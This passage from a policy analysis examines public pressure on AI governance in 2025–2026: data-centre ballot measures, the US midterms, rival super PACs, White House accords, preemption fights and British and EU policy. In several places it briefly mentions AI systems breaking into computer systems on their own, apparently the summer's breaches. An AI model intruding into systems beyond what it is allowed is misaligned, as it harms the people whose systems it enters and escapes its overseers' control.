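Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This defends the analogy as a tool for designing policy, but gives less support to activists who use it to predict success. Hatz sorts the literature into four areas, none of which is public protest.

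Nuclear weapons and frontier AI are funded differently, which matters especially for campaigners. Governments paid for nuclear weapons, so American protesters could press the legislators who voted on the money, and Congress could limit the MX missile by refusing funds. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a legislature that wants to stop it has to pass a new law. That is much harder than withholding a budget and gives opponents many more chances to block it.

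In other ways, AI campaigners are in a better position than when Harrison wrote. He thought AI lacked a "warning shot" like Hiroshima or the Fukushima reactor accident, and that a pause had few allies among politicians. Campaigners can now point to the Hugging Face breach and to sponsors in two legislatures. Experts are also openly divided, which Meyer considers one of the main conditions for a nuclear protest movement to grow.

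A large movement hasn't followed, but it may be too early to expect one. SANE began three years after the Castle Bravo test, and the huge New York rally of June 1982 came more than two years after Forsberg published her call for a freeze. If AI campaigners are right about how fast the technology is moving, a movement that grows as slowly as the nuclear ones did could arrive after the decisions it was meant to influence.

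## Data centres, AI and the United States elections of November 2026

The marches against superintelligence in 2026 drew a few hundred people each. Far more Americans objected to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. On 3 November, voters in ten states voted against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures about data centres. The same day, Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, won both houses of Congress. Some of them saw the result as a mandate to rein in the AI industry.

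### From electricity bills to a national issue

The opposition started locally. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups challenged Elon Musk's company xAI over pollution from its facility and the lack of public oversight. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the later movement to that dispute. Elsewhere people complained about water, noise and, above all, electricity, because they feared utilities would pass on to them the cost of supplying such large customers.

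Electricity was already a political issue in New Jersey in November 2025, when about six in ten voters called their utility bills a major problem, according to WHYY's *In Election 2025, the economy's still the main thing* (2025). That month Fortune (2025) cited a poll in which only 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was among those worried about electricity rates. But no exit poll had yet included a question about whether people were voting with data centres in mind.

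By late August 2026, disputes over data centres had "transformed the midterm election landscape", according to Levy (2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). Donald Trump defended the industry, saying that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data centre. His defence gave Democrats a national opponent on an issue that town councils had previously handled.

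Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on a survey that month of 1,000 American adults. Sixty-five per cent opposed having a data centre built in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Explaining their views in their own words, respondents most often mentioned environmental damage (28 per cent), followed by quality of life (15 per cent), distrust of AI and its makers (13 per cent), and utility costs (10 per cent).

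Fear of losing work doesn't appear in that list, but campaigners and pollsters kept hearing it. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a panel that people in his focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) also quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns and found young union members in Michigan worried about the careers they were just starting. Data centres are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, and the only part that most people could vote against.

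According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit (2026), concern about AI grew during 2026 amid both the data-centre backlash and a series of AI-enabled hacks. That is plausible, but the hacks can't have started the opposition, which was well under way in 2025. Even in the August survey, which came soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, twice as many people mentioned the environment as mentioned distrust of AI.

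### The ballot measures

Bonatesta (2026) lists the 41 measures by state in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| State | Measures | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Approved 15 limits, including 3 full bans and 8 partial bans, and rejected 6 measures that favoured data centres |
| Illinois | 7 | Approved 2 statements of opposition and rejected 5 of support, all non-binding |
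| Maine | 4 | Approved 3 six-month moratoriums and a partial ban |
| Kansas | 3 | Approved 3 partial bans |
| California and Florida | 1 each | Approved full bans |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Required voters' approval for a site in Janesville if it costs more than $450 million |
| Nevada | 1 | Refused to allow data centres on an area of land in Boulder City |
| New Jersey | 1 | Rejected a non-binding statement of support |
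| North Dakota | 1 | Rejected a review requirement in Harwood, the industry's only win |

Only five measures on the list were full bans, and nine had no legal force. The list therefore doesn't support Mother Jones's claim that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent voted against data centres, but the Illinois measures were only advisory.

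Many of the binding measures set limits that some projects could meet. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, as the most common approach, particularly in the Midwest. State law often protects projects that already have approval. One of the strictest measures was in Kansas, where The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports a ten-year ban on facilities using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

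These votes are better evidence than most polls of what people wanted near their homes, though, because voters were deciding on a definite proposal and the result often bound their town. More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters sided against data centres. A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1.

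Places that hold such votes are not typical, since people are more likely to collect signatures where a developer has already arrived. But Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted. In the exit poll, 76 per cent of voters nationally said they would oppose a data centre in their community, almost the same share as in the towns that held referendums.

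### Texas, Ohio, Georgia and South Carolina

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that an advocacy group found the state was still issuing some. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and promised a full moratorium, and she won the election. In the Senate race, the Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, who had also turned against data centres.

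Abbott's change of position is the best example of responsiveness to public opinion in these elections. His preference was on record, public opinion turned against it, and he changed his position before anyone voted. He was, however, a governor deciding on building permits, not a president deciding on security. He still lost the election. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, thought Abbott might have done better had he acted earlier and more firmly, but that the margin was too large to say he would have won.

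In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat from Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers", according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Environmental groups predictably credited the issue for Brown's victory. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee provided more telling evidence earlier in the year, when it warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

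Georgia's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, won decisively. His victory speech went beyond data centres, and he said that technology magnates "build bunkers" while warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) reports that Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to restrict data centres.

The biggest surprise was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in the last weeks of the campaign. But it also reports that Andrews campaigned on a range of technology issues, including protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, so her victory is weak evidence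 of how voters felt about data centres.

### What the exit poll measured

In the main exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. According to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten called corruption crucial or major, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. The research company SSRS ran the poll for a group of broadcasters and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Each outlet published the results as its own, so matching figures on different channels are not independent evidence.

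The 56 per cent figure soon appeared in headlines. But the question asked about AI and data centres together, and journalists shortened it in different ways. Nazzaro and Frazin reported the result as being about data centres, while the Associated Press wrote that about a quarter of voters called AI crucial. Someone angry about a substation and someone afraid of losing an office job could give the same answer, so the results can't be used to tell these concerns apart.

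When other pollsters asked people to choose a single issue, few chose AI. In an October NBC News poll, 3 per cent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In a New York Times/Siena poll that month, less than 1 per cent said AI and data centres mattered most to their vote for Congress. Buchanan's firm found 1 per cent after the election. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports Associated Press figures in which about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

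These results are compatible, because a voter who rates issues one at a time can call all of them major, while a voter who must pick one will usually pick prices. Together they show that people were thinking about AI but gave it low priority compared with the economy. Reason's Christian Britschgi replies that 3 per cent is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024, and that some of the anger about the cost of living was about electricity. He has a point, although his argument about electricity makes data centres part of a complaint about prices.

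State results are another reason for caution. The share calling AI and data centres crucial or major was 55 per cent in Ohio, 57 per cent in Texas and 53 per cent in Mississippi. Ohio had half the country's ballot measures and a Senate candidate who had centred his campaign on the subject. If the campaign had made the issue decisive there, Ohio's figure would probably have been well above the national 56 per cent.

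### Trump, prices and data centres

Only 38 per cent of voters approved of Trump's performance. Consumer prices had risen 3.7 per cent in a year, and about two-thirds of voters said his policies had fuelled inflation, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Voters could also blame him for tariffs and a war with Iran, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting".

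The survey researchers who polled in August think data centres made some difference. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had lost patience with Trump may have turned against data centres partly because he kept praising them, in which case dislike of Trump would explain both their opposition and their voting plans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still mostly voted Republican.

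Advertising results are no clearer. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, nearly all of them negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. But Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had changed sides too, which left less to argue about. Democrats may also have used these advertisements most in seats that were hard to win, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of whether the advertisements worked.

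The data centre issue probably helped Democrats in Texas and Ohio, where Republicans had a record to defend, but it is hard to identify a race that it decided. It may have had a larger effect on what candidates of both parties felt able to say.

### The super PACs

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, an industry-backed network launched in August 2025, wants a single national framework for AI. Journalists cited in HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises campaign records and press reports, interpret this as federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on AI. Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set out to counter Leading the Future.

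| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, its head Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules, including transparency from frontier AI companies, with states free to make their own |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
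| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races and Public First 59 per cent. This doesn't mean that Leading the Future's money worked better, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. HR NEWS reports that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

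The networks fought hardest in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's law on AI safety, and Leading the Future made him its first target. He lost to Micah Lasher by about four points. Leading the Future claimed a victory, perhaps rightly, but according to campaign records, it spent about $8.2 million against Bores while Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. The governor, the retiring congressman and a separate super PAC that spent $10 million also backed Lasher. Because the AI networks spent more for Bores than against him, his loss is weak evidence that the industry's money can defeat a candidate.

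The campaign against Bores lost Leading the Future support from donors. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to add $25 million to the $25 million he had already given. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most sweeping state AI laws. By electing them, voters in those districts changed who makes policy, though two new members are few in a House of 435.

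Musk put more than $445 million into the election, far more than either AI network did, and most of it went to support Republicans. He spent about half of his total in Texas, where Republicans lost nearly every statewide race.

### Company money and citizen pressure

The definition of public pressure is too broad. A venture capitalist is a citizen outside government, so a donation to Leading the Future or Public First fits it. By the same reasoning, an AI company's lobbying budget would count as a sign of what the public wants, which it clearly is not.

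It makes more sense to measure public pressure by votes and leave out donations. Rutinel's voters put pressure on the government whoever paid for his leaflets, while a donation shows only what the donor wants. That includes donations from the side that favours regulation. Anthropic sells frontier AI, was preparing to go public, and could gain or lose from the rules that Public First promotes. Its support may well be sincere, and HR NEWS reports that it gave to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not be spent on elections. But the contest in Manhattan was largely between rival parts of the AI industry.

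The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donation are harder to classify. They have money at stake, but they opposed their employer's president, apparently for political reasons, so their protest looks more like citizen pressure than his donation does. The town referendums are the easiest to classify as citizen pressure, because local people started most of them, the industry opposed them, and no AI company had an obvious reason to want them to pass.

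### The argument over a mandate

Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He wanted the new majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

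The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, is more cautious. It points out that 21 of the measures restricting data centres were in Ohio, and that these ranged from bans to ordinary zoning rules. By Bonatesta's count, six of the 21 refused something the industry wanted. Cato also cites the Siena result and a Gallup poll that ranked AI and data centres tenth of 11 issues, ahead only of climate change. Cato favours light regulation of AI, so it has a reason to play down the backlash, but it accepts that towns should be free to refuse data centres. It objects to politicians such as Bernie Sanders treating local refusals as grounds for a national ban. Mamo, who worked for the winning side, had a similar worry, because some parts of the country want the investment.

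Cato is right about salience, and little evidence supports the claim that voters sent Democrats to Washington mainly to regulate AI. But politicians can act on an issue even if it doesn't rank first. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. About six in ten voters in the exit poll thought AI would hurt society more than help it. Members of Congress can therefore expect most voters to approve if they vote for stricter rules, but few to punish them if they fail to act, which gives the industry room to delay.

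### A vote about buildings

As Bonatesta describes them, the 41 measures dealt with land, power, water, tax incentives and who approves a project. None concerned what AI systems can do. A company could satisfy many of these demands by paying for its own electricity, or it could build somewhere else, as the Army did when suburbs rejected its missile defence sites. After the vote, Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, and Musk wrote that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing". Moving data centres to either place would not reduce the danger from an AI system that nobody could control.

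The votes might still slow AI down. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short moratoriums that could affect about 45 per cent of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. Training frontier models takes a lot of computing, so people who want a pause may welcome the delay whatever the voters' reasons were. But the pause would be unreliable, because it would leave existing computers running, make approved sites more valuable, and end if developers found a way to lower people's bills.

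Some voters clearly had AI in mind. CBS News found that views of data centres were connected to views of AI, and Persily thinks wider anxiety about the technology affected how people saw the buildings. But people distrust AI because of worries about job losses, surveillance and chatbots as well as catastrophe, and someone with all these worries may not support a limit on training the most capable models. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people about that limit separately from data centres, and ask how much it would affect their vote. One respondent in the August survey came close to the safety campaigners' position, wanting AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". The researchers quoted that answer as an example of the distrust that 13 per cent of respondents expressed.

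## What national leaders did about AI as public concern grew, 2025 to 2026

The local votes on data centres could not bind Congress or the president, who decide whether companies building frontier AI must follow national rules. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Britain had none either, and the European Union had postponed part of its AI Act. The table lists the main decisions and their legal force.

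| Date | Decision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The US Senate removes a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | State laws stay in force |
| September and December 2025 | California and New York enact frontier AI laws | Binding, in New York from January 2027 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders lawsuits against state AI laws | Binding on federal agencies, but repeals no state law |
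| July 2026 | The EU delays its rules for high-risk AI and adds two bans | Binding |
| September 2026 | The United States and China agree to hold talks on AI | A diplomatic commitment with no limits on AI |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House safety accord | Voluntary |
| September 2026 | Trump renames AI "super intelligence" | Changes the government's wording only |
| November 2026 | The US Commerce Department restricts Chinese developers' access to advanced chips abroad | Binding |
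| November 2026 | The Senate advances a bill with protections for electricity customers | Not yet law |

### The Senate vote of July 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried a simple version of federal preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

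Leicht credits public opposition, but state politicians probably mattered at least as much. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium, which would have cancelled their own states' laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, but abandoned it because she thought it would let technology companies exploit children and artists. The vote margin also overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost.

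The vote is still good evidence that the industry could lose in Congress when voters, governors and some of the president's allies all opposed it. But these opponents only had to block a law, and nobody had yet managed the harder task of passing one.

### Preemption without Congress

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to preempt state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). After that effort failed too, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

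In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither measure is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

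Public opposition had helped to defeat the moratorium, but five months later Trump pursued the same policy through an executive order, which doesn't need a vote in Congress. He seems to have been influenced more by the industry's wish for uniform rules and his own belief that regulation would help China than by public opinion.

The order could still put pressure on states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version, which relies on notifying people, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's politicians had doubts about the old law before the lawsuits, so federal pressure doesn't fully explain the change. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

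### How state laws reach Washington

California's law of September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, shortly after Trump's order. Illinois has concentrated on particular kinds of AI, such as systems that discriminate in hiring or offer therapy, which are closer to most people's daily lives than the dangers the California and New York laws address.

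Public support helped the legislators who wrote these laws, but it wasn't enough on its own. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. The version he signed a year later required much less of AI companies.

A developer can't easily build one model for California and another for Ohio, so a strict state law can affect what the developer does everywhere. The Cato Institute complains that a California or New York law "could become de facto federal regulation". By the industry's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Companies that dislike having different laws in different states have a reason to ask Congress for a single national law, and members of Congress who want safety rules can then demand them in return.

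Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the main attempt at such a bargain. Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covered only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

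State laws give the public some influence over a national decision that it can't easily affect directly. Voters can replace a state legislator more easily than a president, and a state law doesn't need the president's signature. But states have this influence only while their laws remain in force, which is why federal preemption matters so much to both sides.

Even some Republicans defend the states' role. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, told a panel in December that states had acted because Congress had not. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes the three-year override, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

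### September 2026

By September the most prominent calls for a slower pace were coming from the AI companies. More than a thousand of their employees had signed the July letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of development, first within the industry and then internationally. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

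Trump rejected a slowdown the next day and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen, but *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that he did not oppose every guardrail. Axios reported soon afterwards that he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 15 September, Vice President J. D. Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans "should not be scared" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

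Vance's suspicion has some basis, because established companies sometimes want rules that keep out smaller rivals. But his reassurance shows that the White House knew people were worried. At first it tried to calm them without changing policy. Members of Congress were becoming more willing to regulate AI, although McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected no quick result.

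On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Another exchange was due by November. According to Axios and Reuters, China valued the American wording, but its own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

There is little sign that public pressure produced this agreement. The summer's security incidents are a better explanation, since AI systems that break into computers by themselves could cause a crisis if another government thought the attack was deliberate. American leaders usually cite competition with China as a reason to avoid rules, but it also makes talks useful, because limits on both countries would give neither an advantage. Forsberg had used similar reasoning when she made the nuclear freeze mutual. The dialogue sets no limits, so it is much closer to an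 agreement to negotiate than to a treaty.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing the need for guardrails, Trump brought the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

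Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described this as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to restrain it. The body founded as the US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Campaigners use "superintelligence" to mean the danger they want to ban, while the order applies the word to ordinary products that the government wants people to buy.

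Public concern may have affected the timing of the accord, which came five weeks before an election. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke at the event about building public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the Hugging Face breach and the companies' own requests are at least as good an explanation. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators, and the accord provided for outside auditors.

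The accord was also less of a reversal than it looked. On 2 June, the month before the Hugging Face breach became public, Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security, which is listed on the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. According to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), the order directed officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers. The events of the summer therefore probably made Trump apply an existing policy faster and more publicly, but they did not persuade him to accept binding rules.

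In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it was to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The force told companies to report incidents and began work on a 120-day timetable, described in mid-October in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its deadline is therefore in February 2027, well after the election. The consultation gives the public a way to be heard, but an intelligence chief is an unusual choice to lead it if the aim is open debate.

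This resembles the Reagan administration's attempt to co-opt the nuclear freeze campaign in 1982. If the White House hoped to reduce opposition before the election, it failed. Campaigners marched again in November, and voters still backed restrictions on data centres. A voluntary promise about audits did not address people's worries about their electricity bills.

### The president after the election

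Trump kept to his course after the Republican defeat. On 6 November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brought, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. He blamed Democrats for a fall in the stock market. The South Korean site OhmyNews reports that he also described requests from within the industry to slow down as a conspiracy that helped China.

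He sounded more flexible two days later. He told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind controls as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. He had said something similar on 13 September, so the interview is weak evidence that the voters had changed his mind.

Competition with China explains some of Trump's resistance to rules, but his administration has not applied the argument consistently. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Trump defended the decision by saying that the newest chips would remain off limits. His closeness to technology executives is another plausible explanation, and he also had money at stake. Alabama Public Radio's *Vice President Vance to visit Alabama next week* (2026) carries a report that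 he held at least $12.5 million in Nvidia.

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the six companies and agreed dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date.

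The concern about models that get into other people's systems seems to come from the summer's breaches rather than from voters' complaints about data centres. Dates make it easier for journalists and legislators to notice a broken promise. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company could therefore face legal trouble over a promise that carries no penalty of its own.

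Vance thought the election showed that voters were impatient. They "don't just want executive orders or tax cuts," he told students in Alabama on 1 December, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*. He asked Congress for a law to protect free speech in the age of AI, but thought superintelligence itself would be "just fine" as long as people stayed in control of it.

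### Congress after the election

On 9 November, six days after the election and with the old Congress still sitting, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bipartisan bill on energy and permits. Among other things, the bill would require federal regulators to protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It still needed amendments and a final vote.

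This bill was the most direct response in Congress to a voter complaint. Senators had already introduced it in September, so the election did not lead to the bill, though it probably made the bill harder to oppose. The bill may also appeal to people who want to build more, because it would change the federal permit system. It does not address the safety of AI models.

The day after the election, Josh Hawley became the most senior Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres, The Week reports. He had already worried about electricity prices in 2025, so the results moved him further in the same direction.

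The FRONTIER Act changed more. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version, which would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

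In less than 18 months, the main preemption proposal in Congress went from a ten-year ban on state laws to a three-year override of some of them, and then to a national minimum. Trahan, a serving member, made the last change to her bill after an election. The change is better explained by her no longer needing Republican votes in the House than by responsiveness to voters. The election gave her party enough seats to ask for more, and may not have changed what she wanted at all.

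Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, short of the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Jones Walker expects them to rely on investigations and spending decisions, while Trump keeps the orders he signed before the election. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) also stresses the veto.

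Democrats do not agree on a plan either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, wants to start with electricity costs. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus that will help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

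The US government acted faster on chips. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports about his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump and Vance. Lau and colleagues describe how members of both parties then tried to add tighter limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, with the support of both parties' leaders in the House. The Commerce Department had already issued a rule on 16 November about Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through data centres abroad.

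Fear of China and a spy scandal explain these steps much better than the election does, because the scandal broke before polling day and voters' objections in Ohio and Texas were not about chip exports. The quick response also suggests that Congress can act on AI during divided government when both parties see a foreign threat. Miller and colleagues quote a Republican lobbyist, Greta Joynes, who said the slogan "beat China" had not resonated with voters, though it evidently still persuaded legislators.

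The election may have more immediate effects in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. If these states pass stricter laws, companies will have more reason to accept a national one, though perhaps not the minimum Trahan proposes.

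### Britain and the European Union

Polls find that large majorities in Britain favour an independent AI regulator. The Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Yet the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

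The British case helps test explanations that rely on Trump. The government had promised to legislate, the public agreed and many lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign, but there was still no government bill. Part of the reason is that few people seem likely to change their vote over an AI regulator. Ministers also want investment from American companies, and The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed legislation to stay in line with the Trump administration. Britain also has no equivalent of California, whose laws give companies a reason to ask for national rules.

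The European Union already had an AI law, so the pressure there was to weaken it. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. Officials had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and companies and governments worried about falling behind the United States and China, but there is no sign that voters had asked for the delay.

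From December 2026, the same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. European politicians postponed rules that most people had never heard of, but they acted quickly on this visible harm after an outcry early in the year over sexualised pictures that people had made with xAI's chatbot, Grok.
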